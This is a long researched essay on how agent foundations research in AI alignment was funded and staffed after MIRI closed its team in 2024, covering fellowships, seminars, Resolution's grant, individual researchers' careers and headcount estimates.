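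Dovetail's next funding came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Dovetail offered places for 2025 at the equivalent of £36,000 a year, in a group of about four to six. Fellows would start with ten weeks, and some could then stay for a full year. Applicants who passed two interviews were paid £200 to write a research proposal before a final interview. Suggested projects included extending a theorem about information and control from one step to many, and finding more realistic conditions under which a capable agent must contain a model of its environment.

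For 2026, Dovetail (2026) raised the pay to £30 an hour, or £62,400 a year, but could only promise a much shorter fellowship. The grant limited places to people living in Britain, and the fellowship had to end by mid-August unless further funding allowed an extension. After six weeks of preparation, a full-time fellow would have four weeks left for research, on problems that Dovetail says usually take more than ten weeks to yield big results.

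### From one fellow to thirty participants

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Its summer fellowship pairs fellows, typically PhD students or graduates, with mentors in alignment. The 2024 fellowship began in London in June, the month MIRI's team closed. PIBBSS lists twelve fellows, two of whom worked on recognisable agent foundations problems.

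One fellow, Magdalena Wache, developed the mathematics of factored space models, a framework for reasoning about cause and effect at different levels of detail. The framework grew out of earlier work by Scott Garrabrant, the leader of MIRI's team. She finished a full paper, which shows that a fellow can produce solid theory in a summer when someone else has already found the central idea, an advantage most newcomers to the field don't have.

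The other was Mateusz Bagiński, who studied what drives minds to pursue goals. His mentor was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years on alignment research at MIRI. Bagiński later organised a month of training for thirty people.

PIBBSS was moving away from this kind of work at the time. Its organisers reported that fellows were doing more with current machine learning systems than in 2023, and they planned to balance technical and theoretical projects better in future. They also dropped the closing retreat for lack of money. The 2025 grant round offered PIBBSS as a whole $1.014 million, all but $20,000 of it conditional on matching donations. Some of its fellowship places still led into agent foundations. In 2026 Kosoy offered to supervise PIBBSS fellows, and said that exceptional ones might get a paid fellowship at CORAL afterwards if there was money.

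### A month in a Czech château

Two projects have used the name AFFINE. The first, in 2024, was meant to raise money for established researchers who had just lost their jobs. Bagiński's programme, a 2026 seminar, was for newcomers. Its organisers call Bagiński the creator of AFFINE, presumably meaning the seminar. The two projects share an organiser, plex, who had helped MIRI's team look for a sponsor, and both were based on the belief that the field needs some kind of institution.

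In AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the organisers asked for $179,520 to run a month-long seminar and up to $1.6 million for a year-long fellowship afterwards for about ten of the participants. A private donor agreed in February to pay for the seminar, but the organisers did not secure funding for the fellowship.

The costs help explain why. The seminar's budget comes to about $6,000 for each of thirty people, close to what Dovetail paid in wages to bring each fellow up to speed. The full fellowship would have cost roughly $144,000 for each of ten people. A cheaper version, with small stipends and rooms at a residence for AI safety researchers in Blackpool, needed only about $60,000 on top of the seminar, though plex conceded that it would probably miss many of the best applicants. Benson-Tilsen urged donors to fund at least that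 version. He argued that learning to approach the problem takes years, and that much of what people gained in a month might be wasted without something to follow.

He suspected that humans would not solve alignment any time soon, but he still wanted people trained to work on it.

AFFINE's seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in Hostačov, in the Czech countryside. *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* advertised thirty free places with board and lodging, and told applicants not to expect to produce new research. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to take part remotely. The organisers had also extended the deadline by two weeks, which makes it harder to judge the strength of the applicant pool from the number of applications.

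Because good mentors are few, participants did much of the teaching. An app held reading material and let participants mark the topics they could explain, so that others could book sessions with them. The organisers also chose this arrangement because they thought that teaching an idea forces people to rethink it, and that working under a single mentor discourages the independence a future researcher needs.

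The organisers found it surprisingly difficult to stop participants from trying to impress them. Participants did not believe that their output wouldn't be judged. Halfway through, the organisers told everyone at a compulsory session that they were putting far too much effort into visible results and too little into understanding the problem. Saying this openly seemed to work better than designing clever incentives.

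A month after the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. They were still in touch with about seven others on average. The organisers warned against taking such numbers seriously. People who have enjoyed a month in a château tend to give high ratings, and none of these questions measures whether anyone became a better researcher. Several of the thirty participants were also heading for careers in policy or public communication, so not all of them count as recruits.

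Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself and later became one of the mentors, raised the most serious objection before the seminar began. In his experience, newcomers escape from a confusing problem by studying something hard but well defined, such as linear algebra. He thought the proposal included plenty of such study but no explanation of how to teach people to keep working when there is no obvious next step. Bagiński replied that the organisers knew about this difficulty and would try to teach those skills, mostly during the later fellowship. Nobody funded the fellowship, so participants missed the hardest part of the training.

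After the seminar, AFFINE's three core organisers applied for funding to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they planned the next one. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and still wants to start a longer fellowship and eventually a permanent hub. Its organisers were talking to PIBBSS about working together. A donor gave AFFINE $10,000 to prepare.

### Why funders paid for some things and not others

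AFFINE's organisers attribute the shortage of money to funders and fellowships wanting legible output within months. They argue that the only reliable way to produce such output in an unsettled field is to accept an existing definition of the problem and solve a small piece of it, so people who might have found a better definition learn not to try. They add that AI systems are becoming very good at well-specified problems, which makes the ability to specify a problem properly more valuable.

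Several researchers who commented on the seminar's funding appeal agreed. Lucius Bushnaq said that MATS graduates often seemed not to have heard even the basic case that alignment might be hard. Kaarel Hänni thought most programmes, though not PIBBSS, trained people to write code for AI companies or produce conference papers. Both later mentored at the seminar, so they had some stake in it, but they probably wouldn't have given their time unless they believed what they said.

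Altair takes nearly the opposite view of legibility. He thinks it is mostly a mistake that the alignment community publishes so little in ordinary academic venues, and he was even open to the idea that aiming for papers would lead to more results. The two positions are partly compatible, because the danger AFFINE describes comes from choosing problems for how quickly they will yield a paper, and a researcher can avoid doing that and still publish finished work properly.

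The Long-Term Future Fund, Dovetail's first funder, announced in August 2026 that it was shutting down, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The fund's outgoing head explained that grantmakers spend little time close to technical work and rarely understand any area deeply without years of earlier experience, which makes it hard to convince them of promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status". The fund had tried to address this by relying on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their week doing the sort of work it supported.

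His other reasons for closing the fund were unrelated to theory. The managers had more attractive things to do, many other funders now supported AI safety, and the unusual grants he liked best created legal complications for the charity that housed the fund. Agent foundations lost a funder that had been willing to back it, for reasons that would have applied even if MIRI's team had never closed.

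EA Funds' replacement fund, the Transformative AI Fund, may suit some of these small programmes. It started with about $1 million and accepts applications at any time from individuals and new organisations. Most grants will be under $150,000, few will exceed $300,000, and the fund doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million. A group like Dovetail could fit comfortably within those limits. AFFINE's month-long seminar would cost slightly more than a typical grant, and the full fellowship would cost too much for the fund to cover.

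The new fund's managers also think that AI safety has plenty of courses and fellowships but lacks organisations able to employ people. That is a fair description of the field as a whole, though agent foundations was short of both.

None of these funders cited MIRI's verdict as a reason for refusing money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes amounts without explanations, so its recommenders may have considered the verdict without saying so. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, which predates the verdict, is still the fullest explanation any funder has given for limiting support to this research. The Long-Term Future Fund, ARIA and AFFINE's private donor all paid for training in the field after the verdict, and none of them could have expected quick results.

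### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient Giving, which wrote the 2016 review under an earlier name, made by far the largest grant described here, to Resolution. Resolution launched in 2026 under the name Sequent and brought together researchers from the alignment team of the British government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution. He and his co-founders want strong reasons to expect that a superintelligent AI will be safe before anyone trains one. They plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once because they expect that any of them could fail.

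Resolution hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million initially, and got $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Of that, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund gave out just under $35 million in its nine years.

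Only part of this money will go to agent foundations. The launch announcement lists five research areas and places agent foundations under one of them, game theory, along with mechanism design (designing rules so that self-interested players produce a good outcome) and games between programs that can read each other's code. Resolution has since formed an agent foundations team, most of whose named members used to work at MIRI, but has not said how much it will spend on the team. A small share would be enough to change the field's finances, since about 1.5% of the base grant would equal all the grants in the 2025 table combined.

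Coefficient Giving's grant paid for a collection of approaches, led by people with strong reputations in machine learning and mathematics. The published reasons for it are Resolution's own, so the grant does not show that Coefficient Giving changed its mind about MIRI's old results. Resolution's founders argue that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theory suits automation because proofs let researchers tell real progress from apparent progress. They also expect some ideas from agent foundations to be useful in modified form on today's language models, long before anyone completes the larger theory.

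Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, whereas the median guess among MIRI's researchers in 2023 was nine years for artificial general intelligence. MIRI's leaders concluded that theory would come too late, but Resolution's founders conclude that people should do it much faster, with a lot of help from AI. They are not sure the help will come in time. They say AI systems still lack the judgement to choose good definitions and worthwhile theorems, a skill people acquire through long experience and "intensive mentorship".

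Resolution does not plan to provide that mentorship. It will hire experienced researchers at various levels of seniority, but for now it won't recruit or develop people who still need substantial supervision. Its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for people at the start of their careers. There are already too few experienced researchers to lead all the organisations funders want to support, and Resolution will compete for them by offering salaries well above those of other nonprofits.

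The effect could be severe in agent foundations because so few people can teach it. If one of perhaps a dozen possible supervisors takes a job at Resolution and stops mentoring, a programme like AFFINE or Dovetail can't easily replace them. But a secure salary might also leave a researcher freer to mentor than a series of short grants did, if Resolution allows time for it. Demski combined research with teaching at both MATS and AFFINE while raising his own money.

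The founders say the likely harm is unwelcome and have asked for suggestions, including positions like postdoctoral posts for younger researchers with their own ideas. They say they are talking to organisations that focus on training, and want to publish openly and share their automated research tools where security permits. The base grant also includes a small budget for outside research and shared services, so some of the $108 million may reach the programmes that train beginners.

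## What researchers and newcomers chose to do

Resolution began hiring about two years after MIRI stopped paying its agent foundations team. In the meantime, the researchers had to decide whether to continue work their employer had given up on, and newcomers had to decide whether to start. Hardly anyone has said they left or avoided the field out of deference to MIRI's leaders, though some might be expected to say so if they had. The published reasons are mostly slow feedback, insecure pay and too little time with a mentor.

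### The researchers who lost their posts

After half a year of discussions about the team's future, Demski lost more research time to grant applications and job-hunting. In August 2024 he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that, for the sake of his sanity, he was mostly going to stop worrying about money and get back to research.

He also opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pledge a monthly sum. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he preferred being paid by people who valued his work to regularly justifying it in grant applications. The highest pledge was at first $50 a month, so he would have needed 167 people at that level to make $100,000 a year. Readers told him to ask for more, and someone promptly signed up for $500 a month, or $6,000 a year.

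Several people, some of them at MIRI, had told Demski that he would do better to continue roughly as before than to switch to something else. So at least some of his former colleagues did not think MIRI's reasons for closing the team were reasons for him to stop. Demski himself thought that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was still the main obstacle to progress in AI safety, and he wanted to keep working on that and on trust between agents.

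Leaving MIRI had the advantage of ending his secret research, which had left him feeling somewhat burned out, partly because it was never clear to him how a good result would lead to anything. He also thought secrecy slowed the work considerably because nobody outside could respond to it, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He planned to write more in public and to open some of his research calls to anyone who wanted to listen.

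Demski carried on with his work. Before joining Resolution, he published work on trust with two co-authors, taught at MATS and AFFINE, and wrote *Condensation* to popularise a theory of how a mind forms concepts by Sam Eisenstat, his former colleague at MIRI. Ordinary data compression makes information as short as possible but mixes it all together, so answering one question may mean unpacking everything. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces. Demski writes in *Condensation and Relevance* that someone can then answer a typical question by looking up only a few of them. If different minds sort information in similar ways, people have a better chance of finding their own concepts inside an AI system.

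Eisenstat kept working too, with the help of grants. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* credits six people, including him and Scott Garrabrant, with a paper on factored space models, the framework that Magdalena Wache worked on at PIBBSS. Neither man seems to have explained in public why he stayed in the field. They may have thought MIRI was wrong about how much time was left, or simply liked the work.

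According to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen instead co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic engineering to produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment. It isn't clear when he left MIRI or whether he lost a post there in 2024.

That resembles what Soares and Yudkowsky recommend, but Benson-Tilsen does not share the usual short AI timelines. He defended his own in Doom Debates' *Is AGI Really Decades Away?* (2025) against a host who doubted that the genetic approach would get far before AI arrived. Children born through such a project would need about twenty years to grow up, so the plan makes sense only if AI is a long way off or governments stop its development. Benson-Tilsen has also continued to mentor newcomers to alignment research.

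### The junior group at MIRI

MIRI also had six junior researchers working on theory in 2022–23. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa formed the group in September 2022, James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January, and Jeremy Gillen followed in May. Kwa described the experience in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), which began as a written interview with two other LessWrong users, Bird Concept and Raemon. Gillen, Barnett and Hebbar then added their own views.

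The group first tried to understand the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the possibility that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations when its good behaviour does not. Later they tried to work out how an idealised goal-seeking mind would think. According to Kwa, they usually took up a problem, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it within days or months. Kwa went part-time in March 2023, when he realised the project was not producing enough concrete problems to work on, and left in September.

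Soares mentored the group reluctantly. As he remembered it, he had told Hebbar he was happy to provide money but did not want to give much personal attention, and they settled for what he called a "sad/grudging shot". He spent about four hours a day with the group in one week out of every six. Assuming five-day weeks, that averages a little more than three hours a week, about as much as Demski later offered his scholars at MATS. But Kwa might have to wait five weeks to learn that he was on the wrong track. He would have preferred a short meeting every week, which Soares said would be a greater burden on him. Barnett thought the group had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising.

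Secrecy made this worse. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas about AI to himself because he thought they might help people build more powerful systems, and the group needed his approval to pass on what he did tell them. Because their purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, they found it hard to tell his ideas from their own, which discouraged them from sharing anything. When they finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

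Gillen found the same year far more rewarding. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. One example of this learning was his search for the simplest possible model of an agent that improves its beliefs without changing what its goal means. He gave the agent a Bayes net, a map of which facts depend on which others, so that it could replace one region with something more detailed, often without affecting the goal.

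Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. To fix this, they had to let the agent predict its own future planning, which led them to the problem of self-trust that MIRI's senior researchers had worked on for years. Gillen said none of this was new to other people, but he now understood why earlier researchers had asked those questions, which is hard to learn from their papers.

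The group seems to have broken up gradually. Barnett and Gillen were still at MIRI in early 2024, when they wrote a report that MIRI promoted in its April newsletter. They argued that without fundamental advances, training powerful AI would lead to catastrophe by default. The table shows what five of the six said about their research in September 2023 and what they did later.

| Researcher | View in September 2023 | Later work |
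|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Theory was progressing too slowly; wanted quicker feedback | Interpretability at MATS, then METR |
| Barnett | Disappointed; unsure whether technical work was too hard | AI governance at MIRI |
| Hebbar | Still fairly excited about a direction he began in June | Redwood Research |
| Lucassen | Took no part in the discussion | Redwood Research |
| Gillen | Wanted to keep working on neglected conceptual problems | Agent foundations at Resolution |

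Kwa gave the clearest reasons. He wanted problems that were clean in the way computer science problems are and that he had some chance of solving. He argued that a person learning a skill should succeed at least half the time, and the group had succeeded far less often. He moved to interpretability and then, according to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do.

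Kwa also suspected, more generally, that experiments might get much further than theory in understanding intelligence, as they had with DNA. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out by theory alone that living things must pass on hereditary information digitally, but it took X-ray images of crystals to reveal DNA's structure. A reader of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, apparently aysja, replied with a long defence of early conceptual work. Kwa accepted that the reply added important context to the DNA example and changed his mind about another example, involving Einstein, but he did not return to the field.

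Kwa is a poor example of deference to MIRI. His judgement that agent foundations was "just not progressing fast enough" sounds very much like MIRI's, but he published it in October 2023, three months before MIRI's new strategy, and based it on a year of his own failed attempts. He also disagreed with Soares on many points. He kept some interest in the old questions. *Thomas Kwa* lists among his posts an October 2024 toy model of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money or power.

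Barnett came closest to leaving for the reason MIRI gave. In September 2023 he was trying to work out whether, even if MIRI was right about alignment, the technical side was too hard and he should "just do communications and politics instead". According to MIRI, Lisa Thiergart founded its technical governance team in February 2024, and Barnett joined it to study how regulators could use tests of AI systems. He knew MIRI's reasoning firsthand and had spent a year trying to do the research, so if MIRI persuaded him, it did so more by argument than by reputation, though it also had a governance job for him.

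Hebbar's move is the hardest to explain, because he was the most contented member of the group apart from Gillen and didn't share Kwa's wish for better-defined problems. MATS's *Vivek Hebbar* now lists him at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, where he works on control and on model organisms, which are AI models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. MATS's *James Lucassen* lists the same employer and subjects for Lucassen. Neither man appears to have said publicly why he moved. MIRI's loss of interest may have led them to leave, or Redwood may have offered them more promising work.

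### Why others came, stayed away or left

No survey has asked people why they entered or avoided agent foundations, so the evidence about newcomers is scattered. Some joined at what looks like a very bad time. According to *Contributors*, which introduces the people behind Dovetail's wiki, Alfred Harwood had a doctorate in physics when he became interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024, the month of MIRI's new strategy. He met the subject through a project, as MIRI's recruits once did at workshops.

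Gretta Duleba left MIRI to work on theory. She had run its communications team for about a year and a half, then helped Yudkowsky write and launch a book. She explains in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (Duleba, 2026) that she had too little to do after the launch and felt better suited to mathematical problems. On 1 January 2026 she began full-time alignment work with John Wentworth, the early MATS mentor. A few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material to study. She had given up a salary at an organisation with a secure budget to do the kind of research it had mostly stopped funding. When she wrote, she was independent and waiting to hear about a grant.

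One of Duleba's readers was surprised that MIRI did any technical research at all, because they thought its message was that alignment was hopeless without a pause. Duleba replied that MIRI had never stopped doing technical research, and that people would eventually need a technical solution because nobody wanted to halt AI forever. The reader's mistake suggests that newcomers might pick up a cruder version of MIRI's position than its leaders intended, but it doesn't show that anyone chose a career on that basis.

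For people already in alignment research, money was a more common complaint. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. One had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and now found short grants too stressful. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Neither was necessarily working on agent foundations, but researchers in that field depended heavily on short grants after June 2024. The problem is older than the verdict. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, someone who had spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher called funding the main requirement, because it makes everything else possible. That person had received nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020.

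Another respondent to the MATS survey wanted agent foundations to succeed but thought it was too early to work on it. The plan was to learn how to take neural networks apart first, so that research on agent foundations could "start properly". Someone who reasons this way will work on interpretability for years, and outsiders won't be able to tell them apart from someone who has given up on theory.

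MATS may have drawn one person away from agent foundations. Asked whether the programme had done any harm, the respondent said that without it they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations later. They thought they would also have learned more programming, and did not seem very troubled by either loss.

A few people have left speculative work because they became more optimistic. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso said he had quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment research when current methods would probably be enough. He did not work on agent foundations, but his reasoning applies to it more strongly than to most subjects. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, the British agency that funded Dovetail, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If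 many researchers and funders come to agree with them, foundational theory could lose support for the opposite of MIRI's reason.

The worry that MIRI's pessimism itself would put people off comes mainly from aysja, who feared, in a comment on MIRI's January 2024 strategy, that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would make people less likely to attempt original research. The prediction is plausible, and aysja knew the community well, but aysja named nobody who had been put off. Apart from Barnett's doubts, nobody in the personal accounts above cites MIRI's pessimism as a reason for leaving or staying away.

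### The new team at Resolution

By autumn 2026, most of the researchers who had carried on were working together again. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team consists of himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, who had mentored at AFFINE's seminar. Three of the five came from the team that MIRI closed, and Gillen came from its junior group. They intend to continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team" and develop new theory for understanding minds.

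Gillen points out that a bridge designer can work out how a bridge will behave in a storm that has never happened and change the design accordingly, but nobody can yet do this for an AI system that will keep learning, rewrite itself and deal with other agents. The team's first projects are a theory of concepts that builds on condensation, further work on trust, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen also wants to protect plain curiosity as a motive, because he thinks people without it too easily drift away from the most confusing questions.

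Gillen writes that the work is "unlikely to be very useful if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is developed soon", and that delaying or stopping the race to build ASI is generally a higher priority than technical safety research. MIRI's leaders said something very similar when they closed the old team. Gillen is writing for himself, so his colleagues may put the point differently, but they have joined a team that introduced itself this way.

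A researcher can consistently accept MIRI's view of timing and still do the research. Suppose a theorist thinks there is a 70% chance that superintelligence will arrive too soon for the theory to matter. The theory then loses 70% of its expected value, and whether the remaining 30% is worth a career depends on what else the theorist could do. A mathematician who has spent ten years on self-trust may be a very ordinary campaigner. MIRI could hire campaigners with the money it saved, but Demski could not so easily become one. This reasoning would also explain why people at MIRI advised Demski to keep going. Gillen doesn't make this argument, and says only that there is value in continuing to "chip away" at what alignment will require.

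The team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up its research. Demski had been interested in this since at least 2024, though Gillen says it isn't clear how much it will help. He had also worried that an organisation devoted to automating alignment research might make AI more capable and so shorten the time left. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid this, but he says that the team isn't endorsing everything else Resolution does by joining.

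The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later, though Gillen gives no date for the interns. For now, Resolution as a whole is not taking on people who need a lot of supervision. If the plan goes ahead, a newcomer could once again learn from several senior agent foundations researchers at a single employer, as MIRI's interns did in 2018.

### The people who wrote nothing

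All these accounts come from people who had some reason to write, which makes the field look more resilient than it may be. Demski needed money, Gillen had a team to announce, and Kwa's group spoke up because someone curious on LessWrong invited Kwa to talk. Without that invitation, the public might know where the group's members went but very little about why.

The MATS surveys have the same weakness. In 2024, only 46% of alumni replied (72 of roughly 157), and 78% of those who did were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing alignment research, to about 90%, if all of them were. MATS warns that its 2025 survey, with 123 responses, is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

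*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, chose participants partly for their diversity of opinion. It approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, so the study includes nobody from MIRI or with similar views.

Anyone whom MIRI's verdict deterred would be especially easy to miss. A student who heard in 2024 that MIRI had given up on agent foundations, and chose interpretability instead, had no departure to announce. If one in twenty such people would ever mention their choice in public, and the verdict had turned away ten of them, there would be a 60% chance that none had written about it. Ten recruits would have been a great many for this field, so the lack of such posts is only weak evidence that MIRI's pessimism did no harm.

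## How much of the change the verdict caused

Headcounts reflect people who stayed away quietly, whom personal accounts miss. The available estimates suggest that after 2022 agent foundations lost a few researchers and most of its share of AI safety research. Much of the fall in share came before MIRI closed its team.

### A small field inside a growing one

Nobody has counted agent foundations researchers year by year, but several people have estimated the number of technical AI safety researchers of any kind. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) collected earlier figures and added a new one, made by estimating the staff of each known organisation and adding about 80 people who worked elsewhere. It counted two half-time workers as one. The same author published a new count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025).

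| Year | Technical AI safety researchers | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | at most 30 | A reader of the 2025 count who was around at the time |
| 2017 | about 30 | Benjamin Todd, a writer on careers |
| 2020 | about 50 | Vox, a news site |
| 2021 | fewer than 100 | A presentation on alignment |
| 2022 | 277 | *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* |
| 2025 | 604 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |

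These people did not all use the same definition, and the 2022 figure ranges from 99 to 558. The author relied on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and called the final numbers intuitive guesses. One reader noticed that the later count had raised the figures for past years, and suggested the current total might also be too low. But nobody disputes that the field grew several times over.

The best sources on agent foundations itself are the "shallow reviews", yearly lists of research agendas with their funders and approximate staff numbers. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* covers 2023, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the latest. The table combines these reviews with the two headcounts.

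| Group | 2022–23 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10 | 0 |
| Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant, after leaving MIRI | – | 3 |
| Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues | 2 | 3 |
| John Wentworth and David Lorell | 2 | 2 |
| Orthogonal | 3 | 1 |
| Alex Altair, later Dovetail | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 14 |

Some of these entries are assumptions. The reviews give no figure for Altair in 2023, and the 2025 column assumes that Wentworth, Lorell and the three former MIRI researchers worked full-time. The figure of ten for MIRI probably includes its junior theorists, several of whom had left before June 2024, so the closure itself removed fewer than ten jobs. The table also omits some independent researchers.

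The later reviews are too vague to improve on this. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* puts MIRI's agent foundations in a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, but notes that some of the people continue elsewhere. For most of the surviving theory, it gives a range of 1 to 10 people. Arb Research gives the same range for tiling, naming only Demski, and gives no figure for agent foundations in general. The reviewers say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so they may miss people who publish little.

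On these numbers, agent foundations accounted for about 6.5% of technical researchers in 2022 and 2.3% in 2025. If all 18 people had stayed, its share would still have fallen to about 3%, because the rest of the field more than doubled. Roughly five sixths of the fall in share therefore came from growth elsewhere.

The growth of the whole field does not fully explain the change, because some of the people who went into other subjects might have chosen agent foundations. If agent foundations had grown as fast as the whole field, it would have had about 39 researchers in 2025 instead of 14. Most of that shortfall of about 25 comes from people who never joined agent foundations, so the main thing to explain is why so few did.

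### Rival explanations

At least six other things could have kept people away. Each predicts a different pattern.

| Cause | What we should see if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| The success of large language models | A surge in experiments from about 2022, and more growth in theory that applies to neural networks than in theory that doesn't |
| Shorter timelines | Slow research of every kind losing people, including work MIRI never judged |
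| The loss of FTX money | A sudden shortage from November 2022, worst for people on small grants, that eases when new donors arrive |
| Hiring by AI companies | People who can program leaving for company jobs, and most pure theorists staying |
| The preference for legible output | A lasting disadvantage for slow theory, starting well before 2020 |
| MIRI's secrecy and its halt to recruiting | Few newcomers from about 2020, while existing researchers stay |
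| MIRI's verdict | A break in 2024, mainly in the research MIRI judged, with people citing MIRI |

Large language models gave researchers a real system to experiment on that resembled the AI they were worried about. Newcomers could test one at home instead of reasoning about a hypothetical system. By 2025, Arb Research estimated, more than 500 people were working "in some sense" on iterative alignment (adjusting a model's behaviour through further training). Many of them work at AI companies and are not included in the headcount of 604. Counting them would reduce agent foundations' share of the field to about 1.3%.

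Hiring by AI companies explains less about the people who left MIRI, since none of those whose later work is described above joined one. The companies may still have attracted students who would otherwise have considered theory, though agent foundations needs a rather different kind of person.

The preference for legible output is easier to document. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. The interviewees strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Employers also had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they hired people who needed little supervision. The lack of mentors in agent foundations is therefore an extreme case of a general shortage, and some of that lack would exist whatever MIRI thought.

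Agent foundations is also unusually hard for outsiders to classify. Altair argues in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* that many people don't "get" it because it studies a real phenomenon, agents, almost entirely by mathematical methods. Mathematicians can prove theorems without caring whether they describe anything real, and scientists expect to run experiments, so people trained in either field may find the work strange even if they have never heard of MIRI's verdict.

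The effect of FTX is harder to trace. The cryptocurrency exchange, whose founders had become major donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. That left the field more dependent on Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, which supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants. Moskovitz wrote that with FTX "it felt like plurality was happening", meaning that the field was getting more than one large donor.

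Agent foundations also lost a sympathetic funder through a dispute that wasn't about agent foundations. Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help new donors give money away, was among Kosoy's funders in 2023. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* also lists $269,200 from Lightspeed for Vivek Hebbar to continue research that began in MIRI's junior group. The person behind Lightspeed, apparently Oliver Habryka, says he stopped working on it largely because Open Philanthropy cut its support for his organisation's projects other than LessWrong.

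Open Philanthropy also announced in 2024 that Good Ventures would stop funding several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Readers who tried to identify these areas named wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, digital minds and gene editing, but not agent foundations, so the announcement does not explain that field's funding shortage.

### Most of the fall came before 2024

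Before 2020, probably no more than about 20 people were doing sustained agent foundations research. If technical AI safety had about 50 people in 2020, agent foundations could have been up to two fifths of the field. By 2022 its share was 6.5%. Even if the estimate of 50 is far too low, agent foundations had gone from a large part of the field to a small one at least a year before MIRI announced its new strategy.

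The supply of newcomers had also fallen sharply before the verdict. MIRI's workshops and summer fellowships had ended by 2020, and the number of MATS mentors in or near agent foundations fell from six to one before January 2024. This timing fits MIRI's secrecy and its halt to recruiting better than it fits the verdict.

By a rough calculation, the verdict accounts for at most 11 of the 25 missing researchers. Technical AI safety grew by about 30% a year between the two headcounts. Suppose agent foundations still had 18 people when MIRI closed its team in June 2024, and would have grown at that rate if MIRI had kept the team. It would then have had about 25 people by autumn 2025, 11 more than it did. That figure includes every departure and every missing newcomer after June 2024, even any the verdict didn't cause. The other 14 missing researchers are due to the field's failure to keep pace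 before then.

This limit depends on when the verdict began. Yudkowsky had been publicly pessimistic about alignment since 2021, and *AGI Ruin* appeared in 2022. If readers took this pessimism as a judgement on agent foundations, MIRI's leaders could have influenced the earlier decline too. But Yudkowsky was harsher about most other safety research, which grew quickly in the same years. People who deferred to him on everything would have avoided that research as well.

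At least one group, Orthogonal, started in 2023 in spite of his pessimism. It was a European nonprofit devoted to agent foundations. Its main project, QACI, was an attempt to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics, so that the AI would not have to interpret human concepts. The founders expected significant progress within "months to years". They accepted short timelines and saw them as a reason to move faster.

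Orthogonal declined. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* lists about three people and at least $438,000 for its QACI agenda in 2023. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists one person at Orthogonal, and QACI is missing from the theory agendas in the 2025 review. The decline coincides with the verdict, but a small group with one ambitious plan can shrink for many reasons.

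### Who cited MIRI

The clearest example of deference comes from a forum discussion about approaches to AI safety that have little money or staff. One writer pointed out that MIRI had stopped funding safety research despite having plenty of money in reserve. The writer argued that MIRI had been the first funder in the field and that its leaders' experience and record gave their assessment some weight.

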